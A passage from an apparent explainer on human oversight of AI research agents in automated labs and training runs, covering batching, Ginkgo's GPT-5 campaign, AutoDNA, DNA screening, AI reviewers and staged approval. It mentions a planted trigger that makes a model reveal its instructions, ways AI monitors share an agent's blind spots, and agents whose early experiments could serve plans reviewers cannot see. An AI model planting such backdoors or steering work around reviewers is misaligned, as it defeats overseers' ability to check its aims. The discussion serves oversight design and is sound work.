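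These figures show how regret scales and are not forecasts. Gao and colleagues' theorem covers a million trials but doesn't specify the constants. Perchet and colleagues' corresponding theorem requires more than about 13 billion trials, even for two batches. Simulations suggest that the pattern appears with far fewer trials. Gao and colleagues simulated 50,000 trials with three options, one with an average reward of 0.6 and the others 0.5. Four batches did nearly as well as a standard method that updated after every result. In one of Perchet and colleagues' simulations, with 10,000 to 40,000 trials, five batches did better than an established method that used about 50. The established method usually had lower regret in their other comparisons, but it would be impractical in medicine. They estimate that a study with a six-month follow-up would take 28 years with that method and a year and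 a half with theirs.

The table covers the worst case, in which the options are so similar that they are hard to tell apart. To also do as well as possible whenever one option is clearly better, an agent needs more batches, closer to ln *T* (about 14 for a million trials). *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits* (2019) gives bounds for any number of batches and extends the analysis to other kinds of bandit, including ones where an adversary sets the payoffs.

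If someone reviews each batch before it starts, the number of reviews depends on the number of rounds, and an agent can learn nearly as well with four rounds as with a million. The batches also grow: in the four-batch schedule, the first three end after roughly 2,700, 37,000 and 139,000 trials, so the last review covers 86% of the trials. By then the agent has stopped exploring, so a reviewer who wants to influence what it learns has to act earlier.

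This result also helps oversight, because if four rounds are nearly as good as a million, people can require a review between rounds without slowing the learning much. The agent then has little scientific reason to object to the pauses, though each review must cover a lot.

Real research may need more rounds than the theorem suggests, because a research agent generates new options as it learns, while the options in a bandit problem are fixed from the start. All losses also count equally toward regret, so a strategy with very low regret could still include one disastrous trial.

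### Ten experiments in one training run

AI researchers can combine experiments in a similar way. They often study how training data affect a language model by training one from scratch on altered data, which is expensive. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) ran ten such experiments in a single training run. They trained models with up to 2.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on 210 billion tokens (fragments of text). Together, the ten experiments altered 1.8% of the text.

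The experiments covered very different subjects. One added maths problems to see whether the model would reason better, and another added test answers to see how many it would later forget. A third planted text that taught the model to reveal its instructions when a trigger phrase appeared. Five of the ten repeated earlier studies, and all five reached the same broad conclusions as the originals.

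Bordt and Pawelczyk devised a check for whether one experiment affected the results of another. They took a partly trained model, briefly trained it on the data from one experiment, and measured the outcomes of the others. They repeated this for each experiment and found no significant effects, although the check wasn't suitable for one of the ten. The check did detect effects where they expected them. For example, training on the answers to one science test raised the model's score on a harder version by 6.2 percentage points.

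Someone reviewing the request for computing time would have seen one job, even though it contained ten experiments. They would have learned little from the finished model either, since it scored 55.15% on a set of unrelated questions, compared with 55.51% for a model trained without the experiments. To review the experiments, a person would need a list of them and the data each one added.

The run also included automated decisions. In an experiment on how often a model must see a fact to learn it, a program tested the model every 1,000 steps and adjusted how often the fact appeared in the data that followed. This allowed about 100 adjustments over 100,000 steps under one approval. Bordt and Pawelczyk could also use the finished run to answer at least one question beyond the original ten, by comparing two methods of detecting whether a model has memorised private text.

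### Six rounds at Ginkgo

One round of experiments in a physical laboratory can answer many questions, as work by OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks on cheaper protein production shows. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* (Smith, Wong and colleagues, February 2026) describes how GPT-5 wrote recipes for making a standard green fluorescent protein. The best recipe cut the cost from the previous record of $698 per gram to $422. Each plate had 384 wells and was laid out for 78 recipes, with four copies of each, plus controls and samples of known concentration.

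| Step | Plates | Recipes | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 146 | 7,502 | GPT-5 worked without examples or earlier results |
| 1 | 32 | 1,656 | Results from Step 0 |
| 2 | 64 | 3,586 | Extra reagents that GPT-5 had suggested |
| 3 | 48 | 3,211 | Internet access, analysis tools, a rival laboratory's paper, better DNA and cell extract |
| 4 | 62 | 4,244 | Results from Step 3 |
| 5 | 128 | 7,809 | A scoring guide written by experts to select designs |

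Smith and colleagues report a total of 29,527 recipes, about 4,900 per round. The laboratory behind the earlier record had tested 1,231, according to Buntz.

The recipes in the table add up to 28,008, which is 1,519 fewer than the paper's total. Repeats between rounds can't explain the gap, because they would make the total smaller than the sum. The paper's discussion section and OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) both give a larger figure of about 36,000 recipes on 580 plates. This figure and the paper's total both work out at about 62 recipes per plate, so the larger one probably includes roughly 100 plates from outside the six rounds, but neither source explains the difference.

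Before each round, software checked that the plates in GPT-5's designs had the right layout and controls, that the reagents were available, and that the robots could dispense the volumes. The team generated twice as many designs as it needed because some would fail. Like the simulation in Google's VERID system, this check tested only whether the laboratory could carry out an experiment.

Two flawed plates out of 480 passed the check. In one, GPT-5 changed the volume of a required buffer to make room for other ingredients, and the mixtures exceeded the specified 20 microlitres. In the other, a unit conversion error left only glucose and ribose in every well. Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* describes what seems to be the first case, in which GPT-5 tried to fit in so many reagents that the recipe called for a negative amount of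 water. In that account, technicians noticed the problem but ran the plate anyway, at a slightly larger volume. Smith and colleagues, however, say they discovered both flaws after the plates had run. In both accounts the plate was run, which did no harm in this case.

GPT-5 also wrote laboratory notebook entries, in which it analysed results, pointed out anything surprising and proposed new hypotheses. In early entries, it reported that variation between identical mixtures exceeded 40% on some plates. Staff responded by changing several stock solutions, and typical variation fell to 17%. The entries also let people learn the reasons for a round without reading thousands of recipes, which would take about 82 hours at one minute each.

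In the first three rounds, the team also had a second AI model, acting as a senior scientist, criticise and score each design. The scores didn't clearly predict success, since the best recipes came from designs with both high and low scores, and costs kept falling in the two rounds without scoring. The second model judged scientific promise rather than safety, but the result is a reason to test an AI reviewer before relying on it.

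People set the objective and the limits, wrote all the instructions for the robots, prepared and loaded the reagents, and repeated the best experiments by hand in larger tubes. According to Michigan Public's *Scientists in 'autonomous laboratories' are starting to outsource work to robots* (2026), two of Ginkgo's founders stress that people are still needed to supply the right questions and constraints. But once people had set the constraints, GPT-5 could analyse a round and design the next in about an hour, and nobody had to approve individual recipes.

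### Requests that still reached people

GPT-5 could use only the reagents on an approved list. It often suggested others in its notebook entries, but it couldn't obtain them itself, so those suggestions had to go to people. It made so many that the staff asked it to rank them. It proposed more than 20, each with a reason and a range of concentrations to try. Staff bought those that were for sale and added them to the list. Several ended up in the best recipes. Most of the enzymes it suggested were not for sale, so it never used them.

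A checkpoint therefore remained when the agent needed something new. These requests were also much easier to understand than the recipes. For instance, the agent proposed replacing the expensive nucleotides because they made up a large part of the cost and cheaper chemicals might let the mixture make or recycle them. A reviewer could compare that reason with the campaign's aim in a few minutes.

This checkpoint was weak in other ways. The only reason the paper gives for leaving out a reagent is commercial availability, so people may have been deciding what they could buy more than reviewing what the reagents were for. The agent's ranking also influenced which suggestions people considered first. Once a reagent was on the list, GPT-5 could use it in any number of recipes, in any combination that passed the format check.

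### Later questions from the same data

After the last round, the team asked GPT-5 what the results of Steps 3 to 5 showed about the chemistry. With some guidance from people, it produced several findings, including one about spermidine, a cheap ingredient. In Step 5, mixtures with spermidine yielded a median of 0.253 grams of protein per litre, compared with 0.131 for those without it. The original aim was to find the cheapest recipe, but the same data could also be used to study individual ingredients without another experiment request.

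Such answers are less reliable than those from an experiment designed for the purpose. GPT-5 chose the recipes to be cheap and productive, so those with spermidine may have differed from the others in several ways. Some of spermidine's apparent effect could therefore have come from another ingredient that GPT-5 tended to add with it. Smith and colleagues call the findings plausible but say that confirming them will require further experiments.

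Large data sets also produce false findings if people test enough questions on them. If a researcher tests all 127 effects in a full seven-change design at the usual 5% significance level, about six will appear significant even if none of the changes does anything. Good scientific practice therefore requires recording every analysis, including those with no significant result. A reviewer could use the same record to see which questions the agent had been asking.

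When an experiment's data have many uses, the reviewer needs to know how the agent plans to analyse the results, who else can use them, and whether a new use needs fresh approval, as well as the details of the experiment itself. Some uses may be very different from the original one. Smith and colleagues note that their laboratory produced enough data to support reinforcement learning, a method that trains AI models by rewarding good results. People who approved a search for cheaper protein recipes might have had different questions about a data set for training AI models to design experiments.

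An experiment can provide direct evidence only about what it varied and measured. Ginkgo's plates measured the yield of one protein, and the results didn't fully carry over to others. When the team tried one of the best recipes on 12 other proteins, only nine were detectable, and six of those were plentiful enough to see with a standard laboratory stain. A reviewer can't foresee every later question, but can list what an experiment varies and measures and consider what else someone might learn from it.

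### Why researchers combine tests

Researchers have legitimate reasons to multiplex. Testing one thing at a time uses more materials, takes longer and can miss interactions. Dorfman hoped that pooling would make inspection less tedious and leave money for more sensitive tests. In medicine, a good batched design means that fewer patients receive the worse treatment. Bordt and Pawelczyk point out that many questions about AI models are too small to justify a separate training run, so researchers might never investigate them without combined runs. A rule against combined tests would forfeit all these benefits and overwhelm reviewers with repetitive requests.

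In most combined tests, reviewers can see every question being tested. A factorial design lists its questions in a table, which can be easier to review than seven requests that arrive weeks apart. Nearly all of Ginkgo's 4,900 recipes per round were variations on the single question of which mixture makes protein most cheaply. A reviewer who understood that question and the list of reagents would have understood most of the round, so the number of recipes per review makes the problem look worse than it was.

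The ten experiments in one training run would be harder to review, although there were far fewer of them, because each had a different purpose. The reviewer would have to consider each one separately. The number of distinct purposes in a combined test is generally a better guide to how much review it needs than the number of samples or runs.

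## What a reviewer can check in practice

A reviewer has to decide whether the equipment can run a proposed experiment, whether it is safe to run, whether someone could misuse the result, and whether it fits the aim that people approved. An experiment can pass any three of these checks and fail the other. The greenhouse agent's request to weigh tomatoes without tasting them is feasible and safe, and the result wouldn't help anyone plan an attack, but the experiment doesn't fit the aim of better flavour. A study that makes a toxin to develop an antidote may fit its aim and still be dangerous to run.

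| Question | What the reviewer needs to know | How far software can answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Can the equipment run it? | What each instrument can do, and what is free and in stock | Almost entirely |
| Is it safe to run? | The hazards of the materials and steps, including what happens if a step fails | Well for known hazards, poorly for new mixtures |
| Could someone misuse the result? | What the product could do, and who would have it | Partly, by comparing it with known dangers and checking the customer |
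| Does it fit the stated aim? | Which decision each result would change | It can point out mismatches, but a person has to judge them |

Google's simulated workbench, Ginkgo's format check and most of the refusals in Toronto dealt only with the first question. A laboratory can therefore run thousands of checks without anyone considering what an experiment is for.

### From one sentence to 11,382 operations

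At AutoDNA, a molecular biology laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, thousands of operations can take place between a request and its result. Its designers described it in *Nature* in November 2026. According to VnExpress' *Tác nhân AI tự vận hành phòng thí nghiệm sinh học* (2026), they asked it in everyday language to write a Stephen Hawking quotation into DNA and read it back. AI agents built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro planned the work and controlled the laboratory, which has more than 20 kinds of instrument. The run took 11,382 hardware operations over about eight days, during which people replaced buffers and tubes and added 108 pipette tips. *人工智能原生科学实验室AutoDNA装置问世* (江, 2026) reports that AutoDNA recovered the message accurately.

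*An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, explains how a request becomes an experimental run. A planning agent drafts procedures with help from a literature-search agent, then drops any that need reagents the laboratory doesn't have. A programming agent turns the rest into instrument code, and another agent schedules the code, runs it and reports the results. The planning agent then decides whether to try an improved procedure.

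In one demonstration of AutoDNA, the user asked for a test that detects a particular genetic sequence, with a reading every five minutes and any value above 3,000 counted as positive. The planner reduced this to three steps: mix the reagents, incubate them and measure their fluorescence. The code was longer because a robotic arm had to carry tubes between instruments. AutoDNA and a person doing the test by hand found the same samples positive.

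A reviewer could read the request, the procedure, the code or the log of operations, and each helps answer a different question. Comparing the procedure with the request is the best way to judge whether the experiment fits the aim. The procedure and its list of reagents also show most of the hazards. To judge whether the experiment could be misused, the reviewer needs to know what the laboratory will make, such as the exact DNA sequence. The code mainly shows whether the equipment can carry out the procedure, and software can check that faster than a person.

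A reviewer should also read the procedures before AutoDNA merges them. The system combines experiments, including those requested by different users, so that they can share instruments. In one study by Wu and colleagues, merging similar procedures cut the total time from about 24 hours to under seven. However, someone who saw only the merged commands would have to work out which experiment each command belonged to.

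### What a simulation can catch

AutoDNA runs its code in a simulation before running it on the instruments. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, notes that this might catch errors such as measuring before the sample is in the instrument. The programming agent corrected a similar error in the genetic test. It had left out a transfer step, so the machines would have heated and measured empty wells. The agent found the gap from the descriptions of how the instruments work. It also worked out, without being told, that the tubes needed lids during incubation.

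Software is good at these checks because they have a definite answer that doesn't depend on anyone's purpose. However, *Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* lists silent failures and drift over time among the problems of automated biology. For example, a simulation that assumes a pipette is accurate would not detect that it delivers slightly less liquid each week.

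Safety is harder to automate. *Safe(r) self-driving labs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests starting with a hazard scale from 0 for harmless operations to 3 for high-risk ones. It also recommends that the software automatically flag low-confidence safety predictions for review. Flagging is probably more important than the scale for research agents. Software can look up the hazards of a familiar chemical, but an agent looking for new materials will often propose mixtures that nobody has made before. If the software had to score every mixture and could not mark a score as uncertain, it would sometimes give a low hazard score to a mixture it had no information about.

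### The debate about AutoDNA

Turner also relays the reactions that *Nature* published alongside the AutoDNA paper. Julius Lucks, a synthetic biologist, questions whether the system has enough human oversight. He objects that people set up the operation but are then no longer involved and cannot keep track of it. Haibo Chen, one of AutoDNA's designers, replies that the laboratory would need a dedicated biosafety and biosecurity plan, with explicit steps at which a person authorises the work and a way to monitor and pause experiments.

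EconoTimes' *Shanghai Jiao Tong’s AutoDNA Coordinates Work Across More Than 20 Types* (2026) describes human involvement as limited to maintenance, but Turner points out that people also dealt with a few equipment failures and interpreted some of the results. Little of this work required them to know why the agents had chosen a particular experiment. Someone refilling the pipette tips could presumably have stopped the run but would have had no particular reason to. Lucks's objection is therefore fair when it comes to purpose, and Chen largely accepts it, since the reply describes authorisation steps as something the laboratory would need.

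An authorisation step probably fits best after the planner has settled on a procedure and before the programming agent writes the code. The procedure is short at that point, and the laboratory hasn't used up any materials. The reviewer would also see the plan again whenever the agents changed it. In a study of DNA synthesis, a user asked AutoDNA for the highest yield in the least time. Over several rounds, the agents changed a washing buffer, added a surfactant and raised the concentrations of some ingredients, which increased the yield of each synthesis step from 93.0% to 98.0%. They then tried to shorten the reaction, and stopped when the yield fell.

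Nobody had given the agents a list of things to vary. Wu and colleagues present this as an advantage, because the agents might find improvements that experts would overlook. But it also means that a person who approved the original request had not approved any of the specific changes the agents made. A reviewer could have authorised each revised procedure with about half a dozen decisions in total.

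In a commentary on the paper, James Zou distinguishes operational safety, which is about whether an experiment will go wrong, from biosecurity, which is about whether someone could use it to do harm. A perfectly executed experiment in a sealed room can still produce something dangerous, so Zou recommends screening proposed experiments before anyone conducts them.

GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* notes that tracking dangerous materials and controlling access to them make both theft and accidents less likely. A laboratory can use the same locks and inventories to guard against both, but a reviewer still has to consider accidents and misuse separately.

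AutoDNA's demonstrations were a mild test of either. They involved only nucleic acids, with no cells or animals. Turner stresses that the paper doesn't show that novices could use the system for dangerous work.

### Screening orders for DNA

Misuse is the only one of the four questions for which governments have begun to require checks on individual DNA orders from laboratories. NIST's *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences*, a page from the US standards agency, describes synthetic DNA and RNA as fundamental to biotechnology but open to accidental or deliberate misuse. To screen an order, the supplier compares its sequence with sequences known to be dangerous and checks who the customer is.

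Until recently, American suppliers screened orders voluntarily. Hopkins (2026) traces the move from industry practice to government action in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, and notes parallel efforts in the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand. On November 5, 2026, the White House issued a national screening policy known as NSTM-6. The nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative explains in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* that anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of the sequence) with NIST-verified software. They must also verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.

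The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in the customer's own laboratory. These machines will have to block any job that a verified screener has not authorised, except for limited offline use under conditions that NIST has verified. This built-in check matters for automated laboratories because an agent with its own synthesiser may never order DNA from a supplier.

A laboratory that breaks the rules can immediately lose its funding and be ineligible for more for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. The government is phasing in the policy over 340 days (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*), and NTI gives October 2027 as the date it takes full effect.

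The policy's main limitation is that it covers only orders paid for with federal funding. Suppose an agent ordered the 1,450 aptamer strands from the Google campaign, most of them about 85 letters long. A university spending a federal grant would have to use a supplier that screened the order, but a company spending its own money would not, although many suppliers may decide to screen everyone. NTI wants Congress to extend the rules to all suppliers, and bills in both chambers would partly do this. Hopkins thinks US rules could also spread screening abroad, because foreign suppliers want access to the American market.

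王 reports that biosecurity experts had mixed reactions. Drew Endy of Stanford University calls the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but says NIST has a lot to do in a short time and may not get the money. Kevin Esvelt of MIT expects the policy to create a huge amount of work for institutions' biosafety officers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University considers screening necessary but only one measure among many, and would put more resources into vaccines and hospital preparedness.

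In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) propose that by 2030 more than 80% of suppliers should screen both orders and customers. They also want 90% of suppliers to correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests, while DNA stays cheap and easy for legitimate customers to buy.

Screening gives a reviewer only limited help with a research agent. If an order passes, the reviewer learns that no strand closely resembles a known danger, but not whether the strands serve the agent's stated aim. The customer check is meant to identify the person or institution buying. That establishes who is responsible for the order, but an agent at a trustworthy university can still have the wrong aim.

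Laboratories that run experiments for outside customers have a similar check at the start. *No, there are not hundreds of cloud labs in biology* reports that getting started with one is more like establishing a client relationship than opening an account and placing an order. Staff can ask in those early conversations what the customer wants to learn, but they would have to ask again later to find out whether an agent's individual experiments still had that purpose.

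### How much people can read

AutoDNA performed 11,382 operations in eight days, about one a minute, day and night. A reviewer working eight hours a day would have about 20 seconds to approve each one. The operations are also the least informative thing to read, because a command to move a tube doesn't include the reason for moving it.

The Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, reaches the same conclusion about AI agents in general. In its 2026 edition, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues write that as agents carry out longer and more complex chains of actions, people can't approve each one. They also describe approval fatigue, in which people see so many requests for confirmation that they start to approve them without scrutiny. The AI companies Perplexity and Anthropic both identified approval fatigue as a core vulnerability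 when they answered a US government consultation on agent security. A laboratory that adds approval steps may therefore get less real review.

Anthropic has also measured how people supervise its agents. According to Bengio and colleagues' summary of the results, experienced users approve actions automatically more often than new users, but also interrupt the agent more often. The agents check in more often as tasks become more complex. This is fairly encouraging, since it suggests that experienced users keep paying attention to the work as a whole and step in when something looks wrong.

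That approach may not transfer well to laboratories. When a program is faulty, an experienced programmer can often see the problem as the agent writes it, and can usually undo the change. A biology experiment may show nothing for a week, and by then the agent has used the sample. An experiment with the wrong purpose may never look wrong, because every step works. Bengio and colleagues call for more research on how people's oversight of agents changes in real use, and laboratories would be a good place for some of it.

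People also tend to defer to a machine's recommendation over their own judgement, which psychologists call automation bias. Researchers at Google DeepMind expect attackers to exploit this with harmless-looking summaries. Even an honest summary can mislead a reviewer who reads it instead of the request, if it leaves out the one unusual detail.

### Reviewing by risk and reversibility

Bengio and colleagues recommend that people make decisions at defined points, and that the amount of review depend on how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is. The Singapore government's framework for agents, which they cite, lists four occasions for asking a person: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour, and any limits the user has set.

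In a laboratory like AutoDNA, the agent would not need approval to repeat a fluorescence reading, because it does no harm and the agent can do it again. Using the last of a patient's sample is also harmless in itself, but nobody can undo it, so the agent should ask for approval first. It should also ask before making a new kind of DNA strand and before anything it has made leaves the building.

Selective review works better than reading everything only if the laboratory sorts its requests well enough. Suppose 200 requests arrive each day, and a reviewer who skims them all notices 30% of the faulty ones. A reviewer who reads only the 20 that seem riskiest has time to read them carefully, and notices 90% of the faulty requests among them. If those 20 include 80% of all the faulty requests, the reviewer catches 72% of the total. Selective review catches more than skimming as long as the 20 include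 more than a third of the faulty requests.

Sorting requests by risk is reasonable when the concern is accidents or misuse, but it works badly for an agent with the wrong aim. The tomato-weighing trial is about as safe and repeatable as an experiment can be, so no risk threshold would send it to a person. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their principles for managing agents, which are meant for malfunctioning, compromised or misused agents and don't address those that work exactly as their developers built them while pursuing the wrong goals. The rule about unusual behaviour helps a little if someone has described the project's normal requests. A reviewer who wants to find misdirected experiments should also read a few low-risk requests chosen at random.

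Bengio and colleagues also suggest relaxing approval requirements as agents prove reliable. Before doing this, laboratories should keep a separate record for each of the four questions. Thousands of operations without a collision are good evidence that an agent can run the equipment, but hardly any evidence about whether its experiments serve the right purpose.

### AI reviewers and their blind spots

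Another AI system can read every request. Suppose that 10 of a campaign's 1,000 requests don't fit its aim, and that an AI reviewer flags eight of those along with 5% of the sound requests, or about 50. A person then reads about 58 requests, including eight of the ten faulty ones. A random sample of 58 would contain, on average, 0.58 faulty requests. Even a mediocre AI reviewer can therefore be very useful, provided that its mistakes are mostly independent of the agent's.

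But the AI reviewer may make the same mistakes as the agent. An agent that wrongly believes heavier tomatoes taste better will ask to weigh them, and a reviewer with the same belief will find the request sensible. The reviewer might then flag only three of the ten faulty requests. Adding another reviewer helps only if it has different weaknesses. Two reviewers that each miss 20% of faulty requests will both miss only 4% if their errors are independent, but still 20% if they miss the same ones.

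AutoDNA's agents have different roles but use the same underlying model. The programming agent still found the missing transfer step because it could check its code against the instrument descriptions. An AI reviewer is most reliable when it has an outside reference of this kind, such as an equipment manual, a stock list or a database of dangerous sequences. When it judges whether an experiment fits its aim, its only reference is the stated aim, which it may misread in the same way as the agent it is reviewing.

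AI systems have not judged experiments very well in tests so far. Neither the second model's scores at Ginkgo nor the forecasts in TasteVal reliably predicted how experiments would turn out. An AI reviewer might be better at noticing that an experiment serves the wrong purpose, because it can do this by comparing the request with a written aim, without predicting the result.

People may also lose track of how the review itself works. Bengio and colleagues report that leading AI developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, including in safety evaluations, and warn that people may struggle to understand and verify this oversight.

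A laboratory can make shared blind spots less likely by using a reviewer from a different developer and having it assess each request before it sees the agent's explanation. The laboratory can also measure how much the reviewer misses by having a person read a random sample of the requests it passed. If the AI reviewer has flagged only three of the ten faulty requests, seven remain among the roughly 947 it passed, and a person who reads 50 of those at random has about a 31% chance of finding at least one faulty request. Checks of this size are a slow way to discover a serious weakness, though the evidence builds up over several campaigns.

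Staff can test reviewers more quickly by planting requests with known faults among the real ones and counting how many the AI reviewer and the human reviewers catch. The system must keep the faulty experiments from reaching the equipment even if every reviewer approves them. NIST will test DNA screeners and suppliers in a similar way under the new US policy, and Turner recommends testing whether the screening in automated laboratories detects prohibited experiments before they run. Planted requests measure only how well reviewers catch faults that staff have thought of, so people still need to read some of the real requests that the AI reviewer has approved.

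## Requiring research to proceed in stages

A reviewer who notices a problem can act on it only if the research pauses. Staged experimentation divides research into steps and requires reviewers to consider the results of each step before approving the next. This restores some of the checkpoints that large batches and branching plans remove, but it takes time.

### A staged procedure

Suppose the greenhouse agent wants to spray the tomatoes with a plant hormone the company has never used. It first writes down one question, such as whether the spray raises the taste score by at least a point, and what it would do after each answer. If it would do the same thing either way, the reviewer should ask why it wants the test.

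The reviewer then sets a limit, such as 12 plants, 50 millilitres of hormone and three weeks. The limit should cover everything the experiment uses, including computing time and repeat runs. Leftover hormone goes back to the store, because the agent could otherwise use it in a test that nobody has considered. A tight limit can also make the agent's choices more revealing, as the Toronto simulations suggested.

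When the trial ends, work stops until a person has reviewed the results of every run, including the failures. If the reviewer is ill, the agent waits. An instruction to wait works only if the agent obeys it, so the company should also hold back something the next step needs, such as the key to the hormone cabinet.

On a computing cluster, a credential is the equivalent of the key. *Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind that lets AI agents run scientific computations on shared machines. Each job carries the identity of the agent's user, and the system can ask that user to approve any action that changes something. The approver is therefore the scientist who wanted the work done, rather than an independent reviewer. One approval may also cover a lot of work, since the underlying software has run workflows with millions of tasks. To require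 stages, a facility could split a workflow and issue a new credential for each part.

The agent and the reviewer should agree on the conditions for continuing before they see any data. The greenhouse trial might expand to 100 plants only if taste improves by a point and the leaves show no damage. Setting the conditions early makes it harder for either party to explain away a bad result. But meeting them shouldn't start the next stage automatically, because the trial may turn up something, such as dead bees, that the conditions don't cover.

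Finally, the procedure needs a formal process for changes. The agent can record small adjustments within the limits, such as moving a plant, and continue. To change the question, the materials or the limits, it should send the person who approved the stage an amendment containing the old text, the new text and the reason. The Toronto laboratory had no such process, so its researcher's request for more measurements went straight into the campaign's record.

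### Where to put the stops

It is better to choose each stopping point based on what comes next than to stop after a fixed number of experiments. Stopping after every tenth experiment, for example, is the simplest rule, but it could interrupt routine repeats and miss the one decision that matters.

One place to require human review is before any step that people can't undo. The greenhouse company can discard 12 plants sprayed with the hormone, but it can't get the hormone back once it has drained into a river. Publishing a result and releasing a trained model that others can copy are also irreversible.

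Research should also stop for review before the agent gets a new material or capability, because a reviewer's earlier judgement may not apply once the agent has it. At Ginkgo, GPT-5's plans still reached people mainly when it requested new reagents. A new reagent can be combined with everything already on the shelf, so the reviewer should consider the combinations too. For computational research, a new capability might be internet access, a larger budget or a more capable model.

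The remaining stops belong where the agent's next choice depends most on the result. A reviewer can find these points by asking the agent to write down its next step for each plausible outcome. A stop is more useful the more these steps differ, because the reviewer then sees a change of plan together with the evidence for it. In the aptamer campaign, the best place for a stop would have been between Rounds 2 and 3, when the agents diagnosed the sticky folds and moved most of their myoglobin designs to other shapes.

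### What the stops cost

Suppose a campaign has twelve experiments that take two days each, and a review takes one day. If the agent runs the experiments in *k* rounds, with everything in a round running in parallel, the campaign takes

$$T = k\,(2 + 1) \text{ days}$$

The experiments take 36 days if run one at a time, 12 days in four successive groups of three, and 3 days in a single batch. These figures assume that a reviewer can read twelve results as quickly as one. If each result takes a day to review, the single batch takes 14 days and the groups of three take 20, so batching saves much less time when people read every result.

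The stops are useful if the plan is wrong. Suppose the reviewer would notice the mistake from any one result and then end the campaign.

| Arrangement | Days, with one day per review | Days, with one day per result | Experiments run if the plan is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 36 | 36 | 1 |
| Four groups of three | 12 | 20 | 3 |
| One batch | 3 | 14 | 12 |

With one day per review, splitting one batch into four groups adds nine days and, if the plan is wrong, prevents nine misdirected experiments. If the plan has a 10% chance of being wrong, the split prevents 0.9 of an experiment on average, so it is worthwhile if a misdirected experiment does more harm than ten days' delay. Running the experiments one at a time instead of in four groups adds another 24 days and prevents only another 0.2 of an experiment on average, so it is worthwhile only if a misdirected experiment does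 more harm than 120 days' delay. Few tomato trials would do that much harm, but an experiment that could release a pathogen might.

A better arrangement than any of these three is for the agent to run one experiment, wait for the review, and then run the other eleven together. This takes six days and still lets the reviewer stop a wrong plan after one experiment. However, the agent can't use results from any of the last eleven to plan the others, and the first result may not reveal the problem. Even so, one well-placed stop can be more useful than several evenly spaced ones.

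Delay also harms people outside the laboratory. People can die if an effective medicine arrives a month late, and slow review can lead an agent to skip tests. In 2020 the developers of Covid-19 vaccines overlapped the stages of their trials and manufactured doses before they knew whether the vaccines worked. This saved months, and much of the added risk was financial.

Competition makes each day of delay more costly. If two companies are looking for the same product and the first to find it gets most of the customers, a company that runs one batch has a nine-day advantage over one that stops four times. If this makes a day's delay five times as costly, a misdirected experiment has to do five times as much harm before the same stops look worthwhile, even though the danger to everyone else hasn't changed. Running larger batches also puts pressure on rivals to do the same. A rule that applies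 to both companies removes the competitive disadvantage of stopping, but not the cost of the delay itself.

### How drug trials use stages

Medicine has the most developed system of staged experiments. Before testing a new drug on people in the United States, a company must send its laboratory and animal results and its trial plan to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). It must then wait 30 days, during which the FDA can halt the trial.

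In Phase 1, researchers usually give the drug to between 20 and 100 people, mainly to study its safety and dose. In Phase 2 they look for benefits and side effects in up to several hundred patients, and in Phase 3 they test the drug in hundreds or thousands. The FDA estimates that roughly 70% of drugs go on from Phase 1 and 33% of those go on from Phase 2, so about 23 of every 100 drugs that enter Phase 1 reach Phase 3.

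Stops within a phase can matter as much as those between phases. In March 2006, at a research unit in London, six healthy men received an antibody called TGN1412 about ten minutes apart. Within 90 minutes of their doses, all six had a violent immune reaction, and all needed intensive care. Waiting a few hours after dosing the first man would probably have spared the other five. An expert group set up by the British government later recommended dosing volunteers in sequence in first human trials, with enough time between doses to observe the effects.

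In US drug trials, a company must also submit an amendment and get an ethics board's approval before making a significant change to its plan. It may make a change immediately to remove an urgent danger to participants, but must then notify the FDA and the board. A research agent could have a similar exception, but only for changes that make an experiment safer.

Some changes need no new approval. In an adaptive trial, researchers examine the data at planned points and may stop early, drop a dose or recruit more patients. In June 2025 the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which writes common guidelines for drug regulators, released E20, a draft guideline on these trials, for public comment. Under the draft, researchers may use an adaptive design if they justify it and specify the possible changes in advance. They should also control the risk of false conclusions and limit who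 sees the interim results.

In any staged research, testing the results at each stage raises the risk of a false conclusion. If researchers test a useless drug for an effect at five evenly spaced points, each time at the usual 5% level, there is about a 14% chance that at least one test will look positive. An agent that stops as soon as a result looks good runs the same risk, so its plan should include a correction for repeated testing.

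The draft's approach would suit a research agent whose plan has a few branches that a reviewer can read beforehand. It is harder to apply when the agent is exploring. E20 mainly covers trials meant to confirm that a treatment works, where researchers already know their options. An exploring agent may think of its best option halfway through, and that option should go through the amendment process.

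### Rewarding an agent one step at a time

An agent could pass review at every stage and still have chosen its early experiments to serve a later plan that the reviewers don't understand. Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), a training method from Google DeepMind, gives an agent less reason to learn such plans (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025).

The method is a form of reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose the action *a* that maximises its reward now plus the rewards it expects later:

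$$\pi(s_i) = \arg\max_a \; \mathbb{E}\left[\, r_i + \gamma r_{i+1} + \gamma^2 r_{i+2} + \dots + \gamma^{T-i} r_T \;\middle|\; s_i, a \,\right]$$

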